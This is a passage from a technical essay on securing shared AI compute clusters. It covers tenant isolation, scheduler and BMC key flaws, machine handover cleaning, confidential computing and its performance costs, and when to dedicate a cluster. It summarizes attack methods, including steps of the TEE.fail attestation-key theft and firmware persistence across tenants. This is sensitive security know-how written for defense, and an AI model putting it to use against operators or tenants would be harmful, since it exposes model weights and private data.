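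The storage network needs to be separate too. In their audit, Nanos and colleagues found that some storage didn't correctly enforce access rules on volumes, and that some customers could reach the operator's underlying network through badly configured storage.

Encryption can limit the damage when one of these boundaries fails. NVIDIA requires cloud companies to use self-encrypting drives, which protect data if someone removes a disk. While the system is running, though, the drive decrypts data for any request that the storage server accepts, so its encryption does not separate tenants. NVIDIA's storage certification for cloud companies also calls for separate encryption and key management for each tenant. An operator can then make a departing tenant's files unreadable by destroying that tenant's key, even if other tenants have files on the same drives.

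| Remedy | Main cost | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mapping | Careful setup for each tenant, and shared speed | Change the mapping or read every directory |
| Authenticated nodes | Distributing, protecting and replacing keys | Read files on the storage servers |
| Separate file system and network | More equipment and less flexibility | Read files through its own administrators |
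| Encryption with keys the operator manages | Key management and some processing | Use the keys to decrypt files |
| Encryption with keys the tenant manages | The same, and losing a key means losing the files | Delete or withhold files, and possibly take keys from the nodes |

The first four remedies protect tenants from each other, but the operator can still read their files. In the Lustre Collective's design, for example, one privileged group of machines can access the whole file system, so an intruder who took over one of those machines could probably read every tenant's checkpoints. Tenants can protect stored files from the operator's storage staff by encrypting them on their own nodes with keys the operator never receives, but the nodes still have to decrypt the files to use them.

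### The scheduler and administrator keys

The scheduler has to verify which user submitted each job. Slurm often does this with a program called MUNGE, which uses a secret key to authenticate the sender of each message. The nodes normally share one key, so anyone who obtains it can pose as any user.

In February 2026, *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) disclosed a flaw that let someone with access to a machine extract this key from MUNGE's memory. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, told operators in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* to treat the flaw as seriously as one that gives a user administrator rights. Clusters that used Slurm's built-in alternative to MUNGE were unaffected, but SchedMD advised against switching to it as a quick fix, because operators can't safely change the method while jobs are running.

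Installing an update fixes the flaw but does not make it safe to share one key among bare-metal tenants. A node's administrator can normally read any key stored on it, so if the company and the university shared a Slurm cluster on bare metal, either could obtain the key without a software flaw. To prevent this, they would need separate Slurm clusters with different keys, or nodes that the operator administers.

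The operator's own keys can give even wider access. At the provider where one key opened every server, Nanos and colleagues learned that the operator had deliberately set up administrator access this way across the cluster. Such a key makes repairs easier, but anyone who steals it has the same access as the operator's staff.

NVIDIA requires a second proof of identity, besides a password, for every administrative interface. It also requires cloud companies to keep audit logs for at least 30 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could have no record of a January theft that nobody suspected until March.

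### The monitoring service that could read every tenant's data

Operators often give each tenant a dashboard with measurements from that tenant's equipment. At one provider, the audit team's dashboard showed the team's four nodes and also another customer's machine. The team reported this, and the provider corrected the display.

The auditors then found a more serious problem. The dashboard fetched data from the monitoring service with a single credential that could read every tenant's metrics and logs. The provider had separated tenants only in what the dashboard displayed.

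The metrics showed how busy each customer's GPUs and NVLink connections were, how much storage each directory used, and the names of projects and running programs. For customers serving language models, they also showed the number of requests and how long users waited for an answer to begin.

A rival could learn a lot from figures like these without seeing the model's weights. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour, the growth of its checkpoint directory shows roughly how large the model is, and a break in the pattern may mean the run has failed. For the hospital, the logs are probably the greater risk, because error messages contain patient details.

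A safer monitoring service checks which tenant is asking before it returns any data, and gives each tenant a credential that works only for its own records. A mistake on the dashboard then can't expose another tenant's records. Nanos and colleagues also advise against mixing operators' internal logs with customer-visible logs, and against letting staff open a tenant's logs without permission.

### The shared Kubernetes control plane

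In Kubernetes, the control plane is the set of programs that accept commands, decide where containers run and store the cluster's configuration, which can include passwords and keys. Someone who takes over the control plane can usually run programs on any node it manages.

One provider in the audit used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like its own Kubernetes cluster. But the provider ran the tenants' containers on nodes in one underlying cluster, with shared control components. The auditors could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical servers.

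Nanos and colleagues then found several weaknesses that made the shared design more dangerous. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date. The rule that should have blocked unapproved network traffic did not work correctly, and the program that controls containers on each node was reachable from the internet. They identified three possible ways for one tenant to steal another's credentials or run code in its environment, and built a demonstration of one in an afternoon using only their own accounts.

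One tenant on the same infrastructure was a company that serves language models to the public. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the model's answers. If a user's AI agent automatically ran commands from those answers, the attacker could also have reached the user's computer. So the people at risk included users who had no contract with the neocloud and may never have heard of it.

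The provider fixed the problem after several months of follow-up, mainly by installing a recent version of vCluster and following its recommendations.

vCluster replied in September that the provider had ignored its documentation. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) explains that the software has two modes. With "shared nodes", each tenant has its own control plane but containers from different tenants can run on the same servers. vCluster considers this acceptable for teams inside one company. It tells operators to use "private nodes" for unrelated customers, and to put each customer's nodes on a separate network.

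Nanos and colleagues had already said that the design went against vCluster's documentation, so the two accounts agree on the main point. vCluster has a reason to recommend private nodes because it sells products that help operators set them up, but the auditors have no such product and also recommend them.

The documentation does not fully explain why a provider would make this choice. vCluster says this was the second time SemiAnalysis had criticised a cloud company using shared nodes. The first was CoreWeave, over an older service whose design CoreWeave spent years replacing with its own Kubernetes service. Earlier vCluster customers did not have the option of private nodes, which became generally available only in August 2025. vCluster also acknowledges that providers often think software rules are enough to separate workloads once each tenant has its own control plane.

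A customer needs to ask whether it has its own control plane, whether other customers' containers can run on its nodes, and which components underneath its cluster are shared. Asking only about the control plane isn't enough, because the provider in the audit could have said that each customer had its own.

Tenants with separate Kubernetes clusters can still share a management system. With NVIDIA's Run:ai, for example, the operator creates tenants and connects their clusters through one central system. An intruder in that system might affect every tenant. NVIDIA's *Performance Requirements* advises operators to keep control servers and tenants' servers on separate private networks, which makes the central system harder to reach from a tenant's node.

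### Baseboard management controllers

The baseboard management controller (BMC) works even when the server is switched off, as long as the power supply is live. An administrator can use it to reinstall the server's software remotely, and so could an attacker who took it over.

One way tenants might reach a BMC is through the management network, which Nanos and colleagues found open at some providers. NVIDIA requires operators to block access to that network from the internet and ordinary office networks, and to let administrators in only through one well-protected server.

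The second is from inside the server. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, explains that the server's operating system can send commands to the BMC over internal connections that don't require a password. A separate management network doesn't stop this, so operators also have to restrict these internal commands. This matters most on bare metal, where the tenant controls the operating system.

Attackers have already exploited at least one BMC flaw. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC software, that let attackers bypass the login over the network. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws with evidence of active exploitation (CISA, 2025). It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The listing doesn't establish that any of the attacks hit an AI cluster.

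### What did Cloudborne show?

In 2018, Eclypsium tested whether a change to a bare-metal server's BMC would survive when the server passed to another customer. The researchers rented a server from SoftLayer, part of IBM's cloud business. They made a harmless change to a comment in the BMC's firmware, added an administrator account, and returned the server. They then rented servers under a different customer account until they got the same one back.

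IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware. It had also left the BMC's logs and root password unchanged. A new customer might have been able to see traces of the previous customer's activity, and an earlier customer who knew the password would have found it easier to regain control.

Eclypsium published the findings in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne. IBM rated the problem low severity, while Eclypsium rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The test showed only that a harmless change survived, but a malicious one in the same place could have controlled the next customer's server. Eclypsium's rating therefore seems closer to the potential damage. IBM said it had made changes, but Eclypsium had not observed them as of ten days before publication.

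The experiment is old and covered one type of server at one provider. Its lesson still applies to neoclouds, because in 2026 Nanos and colleagues found providers that reused machines without setting them up from scratch.

### Handing a machine to the next tenant

An operator has to remove both the previous tenant's secrets and anything that tenant may have added:

| What may remain | Why it matters | What the operator needs to do |
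|---|---|---|
| Files and keys on local disks | The next tenant could read data or use an old storage key | Erase the disks and cancel the keys |
| Data in main memory and accelerator memory | It may include prompts, records or weights | Clear both kinds of memory |
| Startup settings and firmware | Malicious code can survive a new operating system | Restore settings, then verify or reinstall firmware |
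| BMC accounts, passwords, logs and firmware | An earlier tenant could return, or a later one could read the logs | Reset the accounts and logs, and verify or reinstall the firmware |
| Software on a data processing unit | It can alter the next tenant's network traffic | Reinstall the card's software and firmware |
| Network and storage permissions | Old and new tenants could reach each other's systems | Remove them and test that they no longer work |

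Encryption can make the first step much faster. Overwriting 30 terabytes of local disk at five gigabytes a second takes 100 minutes, but destroying the drives' encryption keys makes the data unreadable almost immediately.

NVIDIA's open-source tool NICo automates much of the handover. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes the main steps:

1. NICo restarts the server with the operator's cleaning software instead of the tenant's operating system. It moves the server back to the operator's network and waits for the change to take effect.
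2. If the operator has enabled attestation, NICo checks signed evidence of which firmware and software the server started.
3. It erases the disks, checks the setting that tells the server to overwrite main memory, and clears the InfiniBand configuration. A server whose flash drives fail to erase stays out of service.
4. It restarts the server to apply any waiting changes to the firmware settings.
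5. It checks the hardware inventory and returns the server to the pool if no health report blocks it.

The operator also has to confirm that the server's security chip and firmware meet the site's rules. Before each server goes to a new tenant, the checklist requires confirmation that the old tenant's network resources and services have been removed.

The memory check confirms that the setting is on, but not that the memory is empty. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* lists GPU memory among the things NICo erases, but the cleanup report has no separate entry for it, so an operator should confirm the erasure another way.

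Firmware is the most difficult part of cleanup. NICo's cleanup guide includes a check that firmware matches the approved version, and lists reinstalling it as an extra step for sites whose rules require that. Eclypsium's altered firmware would probably have passed a version check, because Eclypsium had changed only a comment. Attestation can detect altered startup software, but it may not cover the BMC. It is also optional, and operators can run it in a permissive mode that leaves them to decide what to do about a bad result.

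Operators can also make firmware harder to alter. NICo locks a server's startup settings while a tenant is using the server. It also doesn't base security decisions on what the server's operating system reports about itself, since a tenant with administrator rights could falsify those reports.

An operator that skips the handover assumes that every previous tenant was honest and that nobody had broken into any of their systems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one tenant in a thousand leaves malicious code behind, and that each of the company's 32 nodes has had 12 earlier tenants, with no tenant counted twice. Without effective cleaning, the chance that at least one node is compromised, which could be enough to expose the weights, is 1 − 0.999³⁸⁴, or about 32%. The risk would be lower if the same few tenants had used many of the nodes.

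The main drawback of a proper handover is lost working time. If cleaning and testing take two hours, a node loses about 1% of its working time when it changes tenants weekly and about 8% when it changes tenants daily. An operator can reduce the loss by keeping nodes with the same tenant for longer, or by reserving a group of nodes for tenants who leave quickly.

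## Can a tenant avoid trusting the operator?

A tenant can avoid only some of this trust. Confidential computing uses hardware to stop the operator's software and administrators from reading a model or dataset while a job runs. The tenant still has to trust the chip makers, its own code and anyone who can physically reach the servers, and the operator can still stop the job. The protection slows training within one server by roughly 10–13%, but the slowdown for a job spread over many servers is unclear.

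### How does confidential computing work?

Nodes have to decrypt stored files before using them. Confidential computing moves that decryption into hardware that the server's administrator can't normally see inside.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model this way on an NVIDIA GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the GPU's part in the process. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft, describe how a tenant releases its keys. Together they give these steps:

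1. The operator starts a protected virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
2. The operator assigns a GPU to the virtual machine and resets it into protected mode. A firewall in the GPU then blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and most of its control settings.
3. The GPU's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. Both derive from it the keys for their later traffic.
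4. The CPU and the GPU each supply signed evidence (attestation) of their identity and software. NVIDIA builds a unique key into each GPU, and the GPU uses it to vouch for the key that signs its report. The hospital's software compares the measurements in the report with the values NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware.
5. A key service that the hospital controls checks the evidence. If everything matches, it sends the virtual machine the key to the patient records.
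6. The virtual machine decrypts the records, encrypts them again for the GPU, and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies them into its protected memory and decrypts them there.
7. The GPU computes on the decrypted records. Its results return to the virtual machine through the same encrypted route.

Bartock and colleagues demonstrate key release by running an encrypted model on sample health data. They don't cover training, but the same steps should apply there too.

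### Whom does the hospital still have to trust?

| Party | What it could still do |
|---|---|
| The operator's administrators and software | Stop the job or watch its timing, but not normally read or alter its data |
| Technicians who can open the server | Attach equipment to the memory and defeat the protection |
| Intel or AMD | Expose the virtual machine through a flaw or backdoor in the CPU |
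| NVIDIA | Expose the data through the GPU, its firmware or its driver, or approve a bad device |
| Whoever runs the key service | Release the key to the wrong machine |
| The hospital's own code | Leak the decrypted records |

After selling the chip, NVIDIA still runs the online services that supply the approved measurements and report whether a device's certificate is still valid. The hospital already had to trust the chip makers to some extent, so confidential computing mostly removes one party the hospital must trust without adding another. But it makes the hospital depend more heavily on the chip makers' signing keys and firmware.

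### What did researchers find in NVIDIA's design?

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a July 2025 paper by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University that was later revised, tested a single H100 because the researchers' system did not support protection across several GPUs. In NVIDIA's threat model, the attacker may control the host operating system, hypervisor and baseboard management controller, and may tamper with traffic between the CPU and GPU. The model excludes attacks on availability and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory.

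The firewall hid most of the GPU's control settings. When the researchers read every address in the relevant range from the host, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 addresses still returned values, and NVIDIA has not publicly documented what all of them do.

The GPU driver encrypts the contents of commands it sends to the GPU's control processor, but not the records that keep them in order. A malicious host could see when commands were waiting, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. How long large transfers took also revealed something about their size.

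None of these findings exposed weights or training data. However, both travel mainly through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, and the researchers could only infer how it protects them. Their results therefore support NVIDIA's general design more than they confirm that data passing through CUDA is protected.

The GPU's protection also depends on the virtual machine, which holds the data before the GPU receives it and has full rights to configure it. Thiergart and colleagues criticise this dependence in their draft standard. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification rely on the CPU's protection, so a CPU failure can undermine both. The draft points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory isolation and the tenant doesn't have to trust the CPU.

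Some attacks on the CPU's protection require no physical access. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German security centre CISPA and Google reported that a malicious host could infer data from protected virtual machines by watching their use of shared hardware such as caches. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that software inside the virtual machine can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. The hospital would then have to check that its own programs, and the libraries they use, follow that guidance.

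### TEE.fail and other physical attacks

Thiergart and colleagues also object that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. An operator's technicians are among the people best placed to carry out such attacks, which researchers showed in 2025 could be cheap.

*Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of their TEE.fail attack, describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The device cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

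The recorded traffic is encrypted, but on these servers the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The attack uses this to steal the key with which an Intel CPU vouches for its attestation reports:

1. Intel's signing software prepares a table of values, and the researchers record the encrypted form of each entry.
2. As the software signs a report, it looks up entries in the table. Which entries it reads depends on the secret key.
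3. The researchers match the encrypted reads to the entries they recorded, and work out the key from one signature.

With that key, an attacker can forge a report that claims any virtual machine is protected. Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU programs without protection while passing both checks. In the hospital's case, the key service would accept the evidence as valid and send the hospital's key to a machine the attacker could read.

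A key taken from another server with trusted status can sign forged reports for any machine, so a dishonest administrator could use one stolen key and ordinary remote access to attack the hospital's server without opening it. The hospital could defend itself by accepting only particular CPUs that it knows are in secure buildings, as some services are now doing, but it would then need to trust whoever secures those buildings.

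Chuang and colleagues used a related attack on AMD's latest server processors to extract a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. In a separate attack called Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted data from protected servers with a module that cost less than €50.

Neither AMD nor Intel treated TEE.fail as breaking its security promises. AMD plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also considers them out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and, according to Chuang and colleagues, has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on current CPUs with an update. The vendors' position is consistent with their documents, but a tenant that hoped to avoid trusting the operator still depends on the operator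 for physical security.

### How much does it slow training?

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured training on eight B200 GPUs in one server, with the protection on and off:

| Model | Normal step | Protected step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
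| About 43 billion weights, only some used for each input | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The delay came from encrypting the data the GPUs exchanged over NVLink, while the GPUs computed as fast as before. The 8-bit format was slower than the 16-bit format even without protection, although it can speed up computation in other cases. Turning protection on also slowed the 8-bit format more than the 16-bit format.

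These figures come from a vendor, Confidential.ai, which employs both authors, and independent measurements of training on Blackwell seem to be lacking. The method was careful in that each comparison used the same server and disks and changed only the protection. But three configurations on one server are a small basis for planning a long training run.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for computation. Basic matrix arithmetic on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Transfers from the CPU to the GPU slowed much more, from about 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which makes confidential computing software. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

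Slow transfers can greatly reduce the performance of programs that serve models. Yin and Wang found losses of 13–27%, whereas Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss to about 1–3% with modified software and suitable settings. A tenant that switches on the protection without adapting its software may therefore lose far more performance than in the best published results.

### Why can't a tenant scale up the result from one GPU?

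A job on one GPU doesn't use NVLink, so it avoids most of the overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured in training. A job on eight GPUs uses NVLink but not the back-end network. The company in the example cluster has 256 GPUs in 32 servers, so its job uses both.

The back-end network is the greater problem. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's protected mode stops network cards from reading and writing GPU memory directly. To reach another GPU, data has to take an encrypted path from the first GPU to its CPU, cross the network to a second CPU, and take another encrypted path to the second GPU. Each encrypted path carries about 10 gigabytes a second, while an 800-gigabit network port can carry 100 gigabytes a second.

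Suppose a training step takes one second, including a tenth of a second for back-end traffic at the port's full speed. At 10 gigabytes a second, the traffic would take one second and the step 1.9 seconds. Yin and Wang raised transfer speeds to at least 34 gigabytes a second by using several processes at once, which would cut the step to about 1.2 seconds. Software might reduce the delay by computing during transfers, but the virtual machines would have to encrypt traffic sent between servers, which this estimate leaves out. Neither paper includes measurements of training across servers, so the actual step time could fall outside this range.

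Saving checkpoints should be less of a problem. If 256 GPUs share a three-terabyte checkpoint equally, each has about 12 gigabytes to send. At 10 gigabytes a second, that takes just over a second, much less than the half minute the shared storage in the earlier example takes to save it. The slow path is mainly a problem for traffic that occurs at every training step.

A large job also requires more verification. The company would have to check 32 virtual machines and 256 GPUs before releasing its keys, and check any replacement node that joined later. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting protected virtual machines took.

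The protection depends on the number of GPUs. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, the multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic to and from the CPU but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose the NVLink traffic, but suggests that equipment to read it may be hard to obtain. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic.

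Blackwell also lets tenants share one server's NVLink switches. Yin and Wang ran two protected tenants at once, each with two GPUs, and neither tenant could see the other's GPUs. But the operator's software configures the switches, and a tenant can't verify that software or the routes it sets. Encryption should protect the contents of misdirected traffic, but the tenant still depends on the operator to connect its GPUs correctly.

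A planned improvement would let GPUs and network cards exchange data with a protected virtual machine without the staging buffer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that initial support entered the Linux kernel in February 2026 and that more will follow. If both the GPU and the network card support the new method, it could remove much of the penalty for large training jobs.

### What can the operator still see or do?

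The operator can delay the job, disconnect its network or turn off its servers. Confidential computing doesn't address any of these, so the company still needs a contract that covers availability and a copy of its checkpoints stored somewhere else.

The operator can also see when the job starts and stops, how many GPUs it uses, how much power they draw, and how much data it sends, including to storage. The company could hide some of this by sending dummy data or saving at irregular times, but both would waste resources.

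NVIDIA reduces some timing leaks by disabling precise GPU timers and detailed performance tracing in protected mode. This also makes it harder for the tenant's engineers to find out why a job is slow.

Flaws in the tenant's own software remain just as dangerous. Attestation shows that the expected software started, but not that it is safe. If the company approved an image containing a malicious package, the image would pass the check and the key service would give it the key. The package could then send the weights out over any network connection the job was allowed to use.

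Thiergart and colleagues describe a related problem inside the accelerator. Someone could leak data by combining operations that the tenant has approved individually, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

### Fingerprinting a GPU without attestation

Many rented GPUs don't offer attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a weaker check that any tenant who can run a program on the GPU can perform. The program measures how long each of the GPU's computing units takes to read from different regions of memory. The pattern of delays depends on the chip's layout and small physical differences, so it can act as a fingerprint.

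The pattern was very stable on an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours. It also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. Because those are different products, the test doesn't show that the method can tell two GPUs of the same model apart. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim.

The delays can also reveal the type of GPU. A B200 contains two connected chips, and the program found two groups of 74 computing units. Reads between the chips took about 30 clock cycles longer than reads within one. A provider that charged for a B200 but supplied an older V100 would have trouble imitating this pattern, because the V100's memory isn't divided.

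Alpay and Alpay checked the location by timing network messages between the rented machine and computers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres a second. If a message takes 0.79 milliseconds to go out and back, the machine can be at most 79 kilometres away. They combined 168 such measurements to place the B200 within 44 kilometres of its stated data centre and rule out 11 false locations.

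An operator can make a machine seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make signals travel faster. However, it could put a relay in the promised city and the GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint would expose a relay, but in the B200 test the network probes timed whatever answered at the machine's address, not the GPU itself.

Fingerprinting gives a tenant some evidence about whether a provider has supplied the promised hardware in the promised location, but it shows much less than attestation does. It doesn't check firmware or encrypt anything, so an operator could keep both promises and still read everything on the GPU. Ordinary GPU attestation doesn't establish where a machine is, so a location check could also help a tenant worried about forged reports from elsewhere.

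### Is bare metal with a strict contract enough?

Bare metal is a simpler option that removes the operator's hypervisor and lets the tenant's GPUs use the back-end network at full speed. A contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI can also limit the operator's access to data.

The difference between a contract and confidential computing matters most if someone at the operator breaks the rules or an intruder steals an administrator's credentials. A contract can't physically stop either of them, but with confidential computing they would also have to defeat the hardware protection.

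Confidential computing is probably worthwhile for the hospital if the fine-tuning fits on one server. The job would take perhaps 10–13% longer, but without it the hospital probably has only a standard contract to rely on. Slow communication between servers would hurt the company more. Until someone measures that slowdown on a real cluster, bare metal with strict limits on the operator's access is the more practical choice for the company's main training run. The company could still use confidential computing to serve the finished model from single servers.

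A bare-metal tenant could also combine the two approaches by running its own protected virtual machines, if the operator had enabled the necessary CPU features. This would give the tenant some protection from an intruder who came in through the baseboard management controller. Neither approach stops a technician from attaching equipment to a server's memory, so the hospital and the company both need to ask who can open the servers and who supervises that work.

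## When should a sensitive workload get its own cluster?

A sensitive workload should get its own cluster when a leak would cost far more than the extra equipment and the likely attackers could get past the boundaries within a shared cluster. Most tenants can instead use whole servers, with their own networks and storage, at a shared site. In the ten-team example, moving two sensitive teams to their own cluster increases the number of accelerators by 8%. Smaller groups pay proportionally more. None of the main standards for AI clusters specifies when a tenant must have its own cluster.

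### Three positions

The cheapest option is to keep tenants on shared hardware and isolate them well. An operator would get more security for its money by fixing publicly known flaws, like those Nanos and colleagues found at neoclouds, than by buying extra servers and running them just as badly. Small tenants may also be safer with a competent operator than on their own hardware. If the university in the example cluster bought its own 16 nodes, it would have to watch for security announcements and install every fix itself.

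Relying on boundaries between workloads that share hardware is risky because those boundaries can fail without warning, as the rapid progress of Rowhammer attacks on workstation GPUs shows. Sharing is still reasonable when the owner could tolerate losing the work, when the teams would trust each other with the data anyway, or when the job is too small to fill a server.

A second option is to give a tenant its own nodes, networks and storage on a shared site. This removes the shared components that many published attacks depend on, such as accelerators, drivers and main memory. Dedicated nodes add almost nothing to the cost of large training jobs, but dedicated switches and a separate file system cost more. The tenant still relies on the operator's administrators and management systems, and on the operator to clean machines that other tenants have used. This option suits the hospital, whose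 most likely threats are criminals or a malicious package on a neighbour's node. It probably suits the company too, unless its model is valuable enough to attract a foreign intelligence agency.

The third option is a dedicated facility, where the tenant can decide who enters the building. This control matters because a technician with cheap equipment can defeat confidential computing. With no other tenants on the site, there are no boundaries between tenants to misconfigure. The tenant can also impose rules that other customers would refuse, such as cutting the site off from the internet. But a dedicated facility doesn't protect against dishonest staff, tampered parts or malicious software packages, and it puts everything worth stealing in one place. A dedicated facility is reasonable for weights that a government might try to steal, if the developer has enough work to fill the site and enough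 skilled people to run it.

A developer can also split its work between facilities. The runs that produce released models account for a minority of research computing, so a company could train its final model in a dedicated facility and run most experiments elsewhere. This would protect the final weights better than the research behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods are spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. If the experiments show how to build the final model, a rival could learn a lot from the less protected cluster.

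### What does separation cost?

In the earlier example, ten teams shared a pool of about 1,316 accelerators. If two of those teams handle patient records and move to their own cluster, the same sizing method gives that cluster 200 + 2 × 50 × √2, or about 341 accelerators. The other eight teams need 800 + 2 × 50 × √8, or about 1,083. The total is 1,424, which is 108 more than the shared pool.

The extra 108 accelerators would cost about $5 million a year at $3,850 each per month, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June 2026.

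| Teams that move out | Accelerators for them | Accelerators for the rest | Total | Increase in total | Accelerators per separated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,316 | 1,316 | – | 132 (in the pool) |
| One | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 6% | 200 |
| Two | 341 | 1,083 | 1,424 | 8% | 171 |
| Five | 724 | 724 | 1,447 | 10% | 145 |

Splitting the teams into two equal groups adds the most accelerators in total, but separating a single team adds the most per separated team. A group of n teams needs a reserve of 100/√n accelerators per team above its average demand, which is 32 per team in the full pool, 71 for a pair and 100 for a team on its own. A single sensitive team needs 52% more accelerators than its share of the pool, compared with 10% more for each team in a group of five.

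Bursty demand makes separation more expensive. If the two sensitive teams' demand has a standard deviation of 100 accelerators instead of 50, a single pool needs 1,400 accelerators and two separate clusters need about 1,566 in total, or 12% more. In a single pool, the sensitive teams can use the quieter teams' idle accelerators on busy days, but after the split they have to buy spare accelerators of their own.

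Separation requires few extra accelerators when teams' demands tend to rise and fall together or vary little, because pooling saves few in those cases. If the correlation between every two teams' demands is 0.5, the single pool needs 1,742 accelerators and the two clusters need 1,773, a difference of less than 2%. If demand is as steady as it was for some of Alibaba's groups, with a standard deviation of about 5, the difference is about 1%. An organisation should therefore measure its own demand before rejecting separation as too expensive.

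The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of a separate cluster. The sensitive teams could no longer run a job on 512 accelerators, because their cluster would have only 341. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, the organisation would also need about two more spare nodes. It would have to buy a second storage system and a second set of management servers, and find people to run them.

Lending nodes between the two groups, as Oak Ridge does with Citadel, can recover some of the loss. If each handover takes two hours of cleaning, weekly handovers would lose much less than the 8% lost to permanent separation, and daily handovers would lose about as much. Lending also requires the teams to trust the cleaning process, which a permanent split does not.

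Whether separation is worth $5 million a year depends on how large the possible loss is and how much less likely separation makes it. In the earlier illustration, removing the 4% yearly risk from neighbours would be worth that price if the loss exceeded $125 million. The 4% rests on invented figures, and nobody has published a reliable real one, so an owner has to choose without knowing how much risk separation removes.

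### What do the standards require?

Laws and government contracts already cover health records, export-controlled data and classified material. Five other texts deal specifically with AI clusters or model weights:

- The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson.
- ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from a European standards body.
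- The requirements for AI clouds from NVIDIA.
- *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), which defines five security levels.
- The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues for the highest of those levels, Security Level 5 (SL5).

| Text | Status | Strongest separation it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Tomlinson | Public draft, voluntary for private companies | Physical disconnection from outside networks, "sometimes", for regulated data |
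| ETSI | Published specification, binding only if a law or contract adopts it | Hardware isolation between tenants, who may share an accelerator |
| NVIDIA | Vendor's requirements, binding only through a contract | "Hard physical or logical isolation" of networks, data and computing |
| RAND | Research benchmarks, not binding | A completely isolated network for stored weights |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Preliminary draft, voluntary | A disconnected network with further enclaves inside it for weights |

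Guo and Tomlinson expect increasingly sophisticated, AI-driven attacks on shared sites, but most of their remedies assume that tenants will keep sharing. They recommend zero trust, confidential computing, and monitoring how tenants use data and models and how programs communicate inside the cluster. They mention that some high-security sites limit how fast data can enter and leave through their gateways, but they do not say which workloads need such limits or a physical disconnection.

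Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says the draft could become binding through government contracts, as SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, did.

ETSI also accepts sharing, even of a single accelerator. A platform must ensure that no tenant can reach another's content, use resources allocated to another or exceed its own quota. If tenants use accelerators remotely, the platform must also be able to keep their traffic apart. ETSI only recommends that tenants manage their own encryption keys and that the platform separate tenants in hardware instead of having them take turns.

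The specification recommends making it difficult for tenants to infer that other tenants exist. The *PAGE404* experiments showed that current hardware can fall well short of this when tenants share a chip. The specification also bans remote access to accounts with full administrator rights. Read literally, the ban would rule out most bare-metal rental, because the customer is a remote administrator.

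NVIDIA lets providers make network separation "physical or logical", so a provider can use separate switches or label the traffic on shared ones. It must also separate tenants' storage and keep control planes apart from tenants. It has to state which technology enforces its network rules and where on the packets' route it does so, which would help a customer find out how separate its network is. When a machine changes tenants, the provider has to clear even the small memories inside chips and reset the server's security chip and startup firmware.

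NVIDIA accepts weaker outside evidence. It requires a SOC 2 report of type 1 or better. For a type 1 report, an auditor checks whether a provider's security controls are well designed on a particular date, but not whether they worked over the following months.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

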